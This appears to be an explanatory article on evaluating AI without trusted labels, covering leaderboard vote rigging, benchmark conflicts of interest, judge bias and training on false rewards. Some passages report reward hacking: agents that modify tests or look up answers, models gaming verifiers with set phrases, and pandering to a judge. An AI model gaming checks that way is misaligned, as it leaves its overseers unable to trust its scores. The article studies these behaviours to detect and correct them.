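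Ranking forecasters by a peer prediction score and combining only the top forecasts was more consistently accurate, on 14 sets of human forecasts, than four existing ways of combining forecasts without known outcomes. The choice among five peer prediction scores made no significant difference. The method assumes that people who score well against their peers are also closer to the truth, which has been proved only under certain conditions. If most forecasters trust a falsified source, those who follow it most closely will rank highest, and the method will discard the dissenters, whose forecasts a plain average would include.

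### Looking for contradictions

Logical consistency is evidence of a different kind, because contradictory answers can't all be right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how badly a model's forecasts conflict by imagining that it offers bets at its own probabilities. The measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If the model gives an event a probability of *a* and its negation a probability of *b*, the guaranteed profit under the betting rules used is

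−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

This is zero when a + b = 1. A model that gives 60 per cent to an event and 50 per cent to its negation guarantees the trader 0.0102, which is just over the threshold of 0.01, so it fails the check. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 55 and 50 per cent pass with 0.0025, while 2 and 93 per cent fail with 0.016, although both pairs miss 100 by five points.

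Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to find errors that two models share. They ask both models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, the evaluator knows they have both accepted a false claim, even without knowing which one it is. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true claim. The evaluator can then be certain of at least six shared errors. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejected the true claim, and the evaluator cannot tell from the answers that the models agreed on a false claim rather than a true one.

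The researchers prove that nobody can certify more shared errors than this without labels or further assumptions. In their tests on three sets of questions, after correcting for the models' tendency to say "yes", 8 to 37 per cent of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the method could certify only 2 to 11 per cent. The method also finds fewer errors as models become more consistent. For example, a model that has fully absorbed the official Argentine figures might give a 5 per cent chance that inflation exceeded 15 per cent and a 95 per cent chance that it did not, which would pass every check for contradiction.

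### Testing an evaluator that claims to know the labels

*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) proposes a test for an evaluator, such as an AI judge, that claims to know the right labels when there are no reference labels to check against. The test, called the *No-Data Algorithm*, borrows from cryptographic protocols in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret. It assumes that each label follows from a rubric (a list of yes-or-no criteria) and a rule for combining the results. The evaluator receives the rubric but not the rule, so claiming to know the labels amounts to claiming to know the rule, and the test is meant to check whether it does.

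In each round, the evaluator produces a new item similar to the one it is labelling, together with a label. A verifier then picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether the new item matches the original on every part of the criteria, and the other checks whether the rubric gives the same list of results for both. According to de Wynter's proof, an evaluator without the knowledge it claims passes *r* rounds with probability (1/4)^r, or about 1.6 per cent for three rounds.

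In a trial on chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data, GPT-4.1 acted as both evaluator and verifier. It passed verification on about 87 per cent of items with a familiar rubric and about 1 per cent with an unfamiliar one. Its labels were 76 per cent accurate with the familiar rubric and 52 per cent with the unfamiliar one, so the pass rate distinguished the task it could do from the one it couldn't.

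A high pass rate does not guarantee accurate labels. In an experiment on strings of ones and zeros, a decision tree passed every challenge on the familiar task, but only 62 per cent of its labels were right. Both challenges compare rubric results, so an evaluator that applies the criteria well can pass even if it combines them wrongly.

De Wynter warns that the guarantee is only as good as the rubric. This matters especially for official figures. A rubric can describe good West Frisian because the evidence is in the text, but a question about Argentine inflation does not contain its answer. The rubric would have to name a source, and if it named the statistics office, an evaluator that repeated the office's false figure would meet the criterion.

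## When the grader has an incentive to misreport

Graders misreport for different reasons, and the evidence they leave depends on the reason. Some want to save a few minutes, while others want to promote a product or keep a funder happy.

### Annotators who save effort

AI developers pay people to read two chatbot answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. An annotator paid a fixed fee per comparison can earn more per hour by choosing quickly and making up a reason. The obvious signs of this are short response times and thin explanations.

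A written explanation is weak evidence that someone made a considered choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited through Prolific made 20 comparisons each. For four of the 20, the page where they justified their choice showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps. When they missed one, their explanations were as long as those for their real choices and took as long to write.

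Participants who missed the swap weren't necessarily lazy. The page made it hard to spot, because it didn't show the two answers side by side. Psychologists call the effect *choice blindness*, and it also appears when people choose between photographs of faces. But the result does mean that an employer can't separate careful annotators from careless ones by timing them or measuring their explanations.

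Wu also measured how much damage wrong choices do, by training two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on a public set of preference labels with 0 to 50 per cent of the labels swapped at random. The usual quality check is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model stayed above 61 per cent with 30 per cent swapped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved with 16 per cent of the labels swapped, and the larger model's with 33 per cent. At 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information, accuracy also fell to chance.

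A short calculation shows why the two measures diverge. Reward models of this kind learn the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another. If 90 per cent of people prefer answer A, the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If one label in six is swapped, A wins only 0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/6 = 76.7 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and the log-odds fall to 1.2. A still gets the higher score, so accuracy doesn't change, but its lead has nearly halved, and other errors can overturn it more easily.

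To test whether this matters in use, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the unswapped labels then scored the selected answers. As the share of swapped labels grew, the selected answers became less of an improvement on random ones, and at 50 per cent they were no better. The corrupted models' own scores for their selected answers still rose as they had more answers to choose from. The highest score in a set tends to rise as the set grows, even if the scores are random, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

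The damage also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wrong labels on close pairs are also the easiest for a dishonest grader to defend, as with the disputed entries in *Doing Business*.

### Voters with a favourite

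Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. Arena fits one statistical model to all the votes to score the chatbots. A chatbot with a lead of *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests, or 64 per cent for a 100-point lead. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers and their supporters have a reason to vote for a particular chatbot whatever it writes.

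The site hides the models' names to prevent this, but attackers can recognise models by their writing style. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), an attacker can tell which model wrote an answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and about a thousand votes were then enough to change the ranking in an offline copy of the site. But the attacker can't choose which models appear. With more than 190 models on the site, a given model appears in about 1 per cent of contests. Min, Pang and colleagues estimate in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that gaining one place this way could take more than 10,000 votes.

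A more efficient method works because one calculation produces all the scores, so a vote between any two models slightly changes the score of every other. A loss for the rival ranked just above the favourite helps the favourite, and so does a win for a model that the favourite has often beaten. An attacker who identifies both models in a contest can therefore use any contest to help the favourite. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary votes moved a small Microsoft model up one place, while rigged voting moved it up 15.

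The crude attack leaves a clear pattern because the account never votes against one model. The second attack spreads its votes over many models, which makes it harder to spot. Both studies used simulations to avoid corrupting the real site, so they show what an attacker could do but not whether anyone has done it. Arena's operators helped design defences for the first study, including logins and tests to block automated voting. These make a large attack more expensive, but they can't separate the votes of a loyal employee from those of an enthusiastic customer.

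### Publishing only the best score

A developer can also mislead without casting a vote, by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 unnamed Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Every score depends partly on luck, and the highest of several is likely to have benefited from more luck than average.

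To measure the effect of luck, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit that noise by picking the higher score. If the margins, roughly 21 points either way, are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

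Estimates of the gain in practice vary widely. Singh and colleagues report a simulated advantage of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage but about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and these can't both be right. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. This is fair for real differences in quality, but a rival who enters only one version doesn't get the same chance to find out what voters like.

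Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on developers to supply models.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets any developer test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. Once a model is public, Arena treats its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes aren't affected by any luck that inflated the earlier score, but Arena doesn't say in the policy that it discards the old votes. If it keeps them, an equal number of new votes only halves the inflation.

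### A benchmark paid for by a company it tests

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses it to compare models from many companies. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch AI did not say so when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model, for which it reported a record score on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying.

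Epoch AI later disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 commissioned problems and had their solutions, apart from a planned set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. An Epoch AI statement quoted in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld problems.

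The held-out problems provide a direct test, because a model that had learned the solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI can see in full. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give the results for two later OpenAI models. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
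| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row points towards a leak, and Epoch AI found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 15 points, so a moderate advantage could go unnoticed. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, which suggests that the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier. If they are, the comparison could hide a leak.

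Errors in the answer key were a bigger problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The held-out results above come from the uncorrected version.

Nothing suggests that anyone planted these errors or that they favoured OpenAI, and Epoch AI published them itself. But the errors affect earlier conclusions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs of various models, which together had solved 57 per cent of 290 problems, and estimated that further runs would not get past 70 per cent. Errors in the answer key may account for part of that apparent limit.

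### AI judges and famous names

The developer of an AI judge may gain from its verdict, even though the judge itself does not. A model can also favour text that resembles its own without anyone intending it. To detect this bias, an evaluator can compare a judge's verdict on its own work with other judges' verdicts on the same work.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then chose the best post for each title, first without model names, then with the true names, and then with two sets of false names.

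Without names, each model chose its own posts 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for an even split. This is weak evidence of bias for ChatGPT and Claude, because each also chose the other's posts about 40 per cent of the time. The evidence is clearer for Gemini, which chose its own posts 45 per cent of the time, while the other two judges chose them only 7 to 12 per cent.

Names had a larger effect, and it didn't always favour the judge's own posts. Gemini chose its own posts 11 per cent of the time when the true names were visible and 51 per cent when the same posts carried Claude's name. Claude chose its own posts 60 per cent of the time under its own name and 18 per cent under Gemini's. Saraf and colleagues write that judges favoured the posts they took for their own, but Gemini's choices contradict this. Reputation explains the results better. Shifts of 40 points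 are too large to ignore, although ten titles is a small sample and newer models may behave differently.

AI judges also often reverse their verdicts when pressed. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers and then pressed them to change their choice. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median judge did so 91 per cent of the time. A developer who can question the judge after its verdict could therefore obtain a more favourable one.

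### Agents that can reach the scoring program

An AI agent that writes and runs code may be able to change the tests that decide its score. Training that rewards high scores also rewards any trick that produces them, which gives the agent an incentive to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, describes evaluators who have caught models modifying tests or looking up the answers. It adds that these loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended scores lower than one that cheats.

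The usual sign of cheating is a score that is too good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends planting *canary cases*, items that no honest agent can pass, to make such scores easier to interpret. An agent that passes one has probably seen the answer key or altered the test. Canaries can miss an agent that cheats only on some items, so keeping the answers and the scoring program where the agent can't reach them is safer.

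### Telling the judge what sounds plausible

An honest grader can still reward false answers if the models learn what the grader already believes. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) analyses this as a game between a judge and two speakers, an expert who knows the true answer and a quack who knows nothing. Both speakers want the judge to choose them, and the judge wants to choose the expert. In the paper's main application, the expert is a chatbot with access to the relevant data, the quack is a chatbot without it, and the judge is a person comparing their answers.

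Suppose the true answer is a number from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. The judge has an estimate that may be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, and considers an answer plausible if it is within 0.5 of that estimate. The truth always passes this test. If the quack's answer fails, the judge chooses the expert. If both answers pass, and the quack's answers are spread as evenly as true ones, the judge cannot tell which is right.

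If the judge tosses a coin in such cases, the quack should answer near the middle. An answer of 0 is plausible half the time and so wins 25 per cent of the time, while an answer of 1 is plausible a quarter of the time and wins 12.5 per cent. A chatbot trained on these verdicts would learn to give answers that the judge is likely to accept, which is a form of *sycophancy*.

The judge can remove this incentive by favouring the more extreme answer when both are plausible. When this preference has the right strength, a quack's plausible answer of 1 wins 83 per cent of the time and a plausible answer of 0 wins 42 per cent. Overall, each answer wins 20.8 per cent of the time, so the quack gains nothing by staying near the middle. The expert has no reason to exaggerate, because moving away from the truth risks giving an answer that the judge can rule out. The rule doesn't reduce the judge's chance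 of choosing the expert, since it applies only when the two speakers are equally credible. The judge chooses the expert 79 per cent of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other equilibrium or more elaborate debate between the speakers would do better.

Some pandering returns under less idealized assumptions. If true answers cluster near the middle, a quack may avoid extreme answers. The same happens if the judge already trusts one speaker more. In the example, if the judge thinks one speaker has a 60 per cent chance of being the expert, that speaker, when ignorant, gives only answers between −0.67 and 0.67. These results assume ideal players, and nobody has shown that human graders could apply the rule at the right strength.

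A falsified source violates a different assumption of the model, that the judge's estimate is near the truth. When the estimate is far off, the honest answer fails the plausibility test. For example, a judge who learned from Argentina's official index that inflation was 8 per cent would reject an expert who said 20 per cent and choose a quack who guessed 9 per cent.

### Checks on graders

Mixing in hidden items with known answers catches graders who don't do the work. Suppose each grader must get at least nine of ten hidden yes-or-no items right. A grader who guesses on every item passes about 1 per cent of the time, and a careful grader who is right on 95 per cent of items passes 91 per cent of the time. But a grader who guesses on three items in ten and is careful on the rest still passes about 42 per cent of the time, so exposing part-time carelessness takes more hidden items, spread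 over many weeks. A grader who lies only about one company's models will pass every hidden item that doesn't involve those models.

Hiding the models' names prevents the swings that Saraf and colleagues found, and it takes almost no effort. It doesn't stop a judge model from favouring its own style, and it doesn't work on a voter who can recognise a model from its prose. The evaluator can deal with the first problem by excluding each model's verdicts on its own work.

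Duplicate grading, in which two people grade the same item separately, exposes errors that only one of them makes. Like peer prediction, it misses errors they share, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. Showing one annotator the same pair of answers again in reverse order catches random clicking, but not a consistent shortcut like choosing the longer answer.

If the evaluator assigns graders at random and rotates them between rounds, a developer who does one grader a favour can influence only a few labels. But new graders make more honest mistakes, and rotation doesn't help when every available grader depends on the same funder.

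Disclosing funding helps readers see which scores to check, though it doesn't correct any label. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, for example, notes that xAI paid for the evaluation of its Grok 4 model and that Epoch AI publishes all results whatever they show. To be useful, a disclosure must identify who holds the questions and answers as well as who paid, and it must come out with the first score. With FrontierMath, the details about access came out only after OpenAI had announced its record.

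A grader whose interests oppose the first grader's will look for mistakes that the first would prefer to leave alone. Cohere had a reason to find faults in Arena's rankings, as Arena did in Cohere's analysis, and together they exposed the private testing and the weakness of the 100-point estimate. An evaluator can let each developer challenge the labels that favour its rivals and have a neutral person decide. This fails when both sides gain from the same error or have learned the same false figure.

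## Training on rewards that are sometimes false

When a developer trains a model on an answer key, false labels in the key become false rewards. The damage depends on how common the false rewards are and which answers they reinforce.

### The corrupted reward channel

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns to act in ways that earn more. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose rewards may be false. In its model, the agent moves between *states*. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a real agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by going in circles and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, an imaginary cleaning robot discovers that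 standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

An agent's failure can be measured by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with the best possible strategy. If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, no agent can reliably do well. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which a state with a true reward of *r* has 1 − *r* instead, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so an agent that collects 80 in 100 steps in one world collects 20 in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For a set of yes-or-no questions, the mirror image is a world in which every answer in the key is wrong.

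An agent may fail even if it knows that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states and plenty of good ones, in which an agent that weighs the evidence about which rewards are false still does almost as badly as possible. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is false.

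One proposal is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another, for example from a person who occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. If at most *q* states give false reports, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from one state known to give true reports, or from more than 2*q* states. With *q* = 2, reports from five states are enough, because at least three are true.

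This result assumes that the accuracy of a report depends on where the agent receives it, not on what it is about. That assumption fits a broken sensor in one room but not a falsified inflation figure, which is equally wrong wherever the agent reads it. The idea of a safe place is still useful, and a trusted sample is a practical version of it.

### Rewards for checked answers

AI developers now widely use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* to improve how language models reason. The model writes several answers to each question. A program called the *verifier* compares each one with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The best-known training method then compares the answers to the same question with one another and calculates an *advantage* for each:

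advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

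Verifiers make many mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In one audit, 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Software tests mostly err by passing faulty programs.

### Why the sign of J matters

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these mistakes do to training. For a verifier, *e1* is the share of right answers it rejects and *e0* is the share of wrong answers it rewards. If the errors are otherwise random, a right answer earns 1 − e1 on average and a wrong answer earns *e0*. The difference is 1 − e1 − e0, which is Youden's index, *J*. Subtracting the group average from every reward leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives

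average advantage of right answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J/σ

Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. Each update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to J/σ and to p(1 − p), since the program can compare right and wrong answers only if the model produces both. Converting the log-odds back into a probability brings in p(1 − p) a second time. With a small learning rate η,

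change in p per step = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Every factor after the minus sign except *J* is positive, so wrong answers become rarer when *J* is positive, become more common when it is negative, and show no systematic change when it is zero. With the error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 from the first section's example, *J* is 0.7. On a question that the model gets right half the time, σ is about 0.5 with or without these errors, so the model learns at about 70 per cent of the normal speed. Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive *J* as "rate, not fate", because their theory predicts slower learning but the same final accuracy.

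They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran the model's programs against the tests and then flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of 594 problems at the first attempt. The results after training are averages of five runs:

| J | Wrong answers rewarded (e0) | Right answers rejected (e1) | Problems solved |
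| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of *J* predicted whether the model improved or got worse, but its size was a poorer guide to how much. A *J* of −0.1 should undo learning slowly, yet the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that it may have started to write programs longer than the limit. The training software gives these programs a reward of zero, which would have lowered *J* further.

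The formula helps explain the difference between the two rows with a *J* of 0.3. The model is wrong most of the time at first, so a verifier that also rejects 70 per cent of right answers gives almost every answer a zero. That makes σ about 0.19, compared with 0.44 for a verifier that rewards 70 per cent of wrong answers. Dividing by the smaller σ makes the advantages larger.

The experiment can't confirm that final accuracy stays the same, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models that had received false rewards were still behind. The prediction also fails in theory if the developer penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, as many do. The model then settles where the rewards and the penalty balance, and a lower *J* leaves it closer to where it started.

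### Results that seem to conflict

In 2025, two research groups reported that models could learn from very inaccurate rewards. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with an answer key in which every answer was meant to be wrong. Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards on some of the questions.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the key that Shao's group had used, which consisted of the model's own answers that a program had marked wrong. In a sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the program had failed to match a right answer written in a different form. Using GPT-5 Pro and human checks, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4 per cent of the data and trained the model on the rest.

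A month later, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) described a similar experiment with a milder result in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced some of the correct answers in the answer key with whichever wrong answer the model gave most often.

| Study | False rewards | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | Whole key supposedly wrong | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Within 5% of training on a correct key |
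| Zhu and Kang | Whole key wrong after rechecking | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.5–10% below training on a correct key |
| Lv and colleagues | Flipped on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% |
| Lv and colleagues | Flipped on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Rahman and colleagues | Up to 30% of the key wrong | Several Qwen and Llama models | Close to a correct key in most settings |
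| Rahman and colleagues | 50% or more of the key wrong | Llama on mathematics and science, Qwen on graph puzzles | Clear decline |

The two 2026 studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 per cent when a tenth of the answer key was wrong and 9.8 per cent when all of it was wrong, and they stress that they found no safe level. A loss of a few per cent with 30 per cent of the key wrong could fit their results and still count as "close" in the later study.

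Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes, using a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

A model can improve during training without learning anything from the labels. The model that Zhu and Kang trained on a completely wrong answer key did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. In a more extreme example, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave a version of OLMo-2, an open language model, questions made of random tokens, with instructions to solve a maths problem, and tossed a coin for each reward. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained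 any mathematics, so training must have drawn out an ability that the model already had. The formula predicts no systematic change when *J* is zero, but it describes only right and wrong answers to a single question, not general habits, such as following the instructions, that help on every question.

Researchers have proposed different explanations for similar gains in the Qwen mathematics models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training prompts Qwen2.5 to recall memorised answers to the test questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines clipping, which limits the size of each update. Under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Whichever explanation is right, gains in these models are weak evidence that other models can tolerate false rewards.

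Rahman and colleagues found that Llama, by comparison, learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones during training on mathematics. Its rewards therefore rose almost equally fast however much of the answer key was wrong, and a developer who watched only those rewards would have had no warning of the errors.

### Random flips and fixed wrong answers

A verifier that flips rewards at random does so independently each time it checks an answer. If it flips 10 per cent of rewards, a right answer is rewarded nine times in ten and a wrong one once in ten. The difference between these rates, *J*, is 0.8 on every question, so repeated training favours the right answer. But if the answer key contains a false answer, the right answer is never rewarded and the false one always is, so repeated training makes the model worse on that question.

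Experiments with random flips therefore provide little evidence about falsified keys. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that its controlled experiments, which flip the results of software tests, do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

A model trained against a fixed wrong answer doesn't always learn it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label *inactive* if the model never gives that answer. All the model's answers then earn zero reward, so it learns nothing from the question. If the model sometimes gives the wrong answer, the label is *active*, and training reinforces the error.

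Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 800 mathematics problems. They called a wrong label active if the model sometimes gave that wrong answer and so was rewarded for it. The model's average score on six mathematics tests was 24.8 before this training. With 90 per cent of the labels wrong, it was 36.2 after training on inactive wrong labels and 21.7 after training on active ones. The active labels were harsher than a fixed answer key because the researchers kept choosing them from the model's latest mistakes. But on a yes-or-no question, any false label is active unless the model is already certain of the right answer. A false official figure is also likely to be active if the model has read it.

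Other errors depend on how the model writes its answer, so the model can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and built specific faults into the verifier. When the verifier rejected right answers in one format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a sound verifier. When it accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving.

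When training rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word, the effect depended heavily on the word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6 per cent with a sound verifier, 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent when it was "python". The model mostly added "Certainly" to a normal solution, but with "python" it wrote code and made up its output. Few answers contained the rewarded word at first, so a developer who measured the verifier's errors before training would have found very few. As the model used the word more often, *e0* rose and *J* fell.

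AI judges can fail in the same way. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve answers that opened with a standard phrase, and by the end of training 94 per cent of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". A model can't exploit a false entry in an answer key across many questions, because the entry rewards only one answer to one question.

### What the formula implies for a falsified key

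The following calculation, which is not an experimental result, applies the formula from Rad and colleagues to falsification. Suppose someone has falsified 10 per cent of the "yes" answers and 10 per cent of the "no" answers in the key to a set of yes-or-no questions. Across the whole set, *e1* and *e0* are both 0.10 and *J* is 0.8, so a developer who knew only these rates would expect training to succeed a little more slowly than usual.

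But *J* is 1 on the questions with a true key and −1 on the others, where the verifier rejects every right answer and rewards every wrong one. The average is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the model starts with a 60 per cent chance of being right on each question, the formula gives these results:

| | Start | Early in training | Later | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on questions with a true key | 60% | 79% | 96% | 100% |
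| Right on questions with a false key | 60% | 36% | 6% | 0% |
| True accuracy overall | 60% | 74% | 87% | 90% |
| Agreement with the key | 58% | 77% | 95% | 100% |

Training makes the model more accurate on average, but it also teaches the model almost every false answer in the answer key. The developer sees only the last row, where the training appears completely successful.

The calculation treats each question separately, but what a model learns from one question can affect its answers to others. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with half the labels wrong, it at first improved about as fast on the wrongly labelled problems as on the rest, and its progress on them lagged only later. They attribute the early improvement to methods the model learned from the correctly labelled problems. Correct labels offer less protection when the answers are official figures,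 which a model has to remember rather than work out. If the falsified figures all err in the same direction, learning one could even make the others easier to learn.

### Correcting the rewards

A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can replace each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − e0) / J

The surrogate scoring rule for forecasts uses the same idea. With *e1* at 0.10 and *e0* at 0.20, a reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.29. Up to rounding, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong answer receives an average of 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.

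Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried this on an AI agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. An AI judge looked at the final screenshot and decided whether the agent had completed its task. They wrote 7,560 tasks for three operating systems and set aside a third of them to estimate the judge's error rates on each system. The success rates on separate tests were:

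| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent per system, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| One agent for all systems, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |

Corrected rewards did better in every comparison, but the reason is unclear. For an agent trained on one system, the correction subtracts the same number from every reward and divides by the same *J*. The group-normalised method would cancel this out whenever *J* is positive. Sumyk and Kosovan instead used PPO, where the correction mostly makes the rewards larger, much like raising the learning rate. A run with raw rewards and a higher learning rate would show whether this explains the gains.

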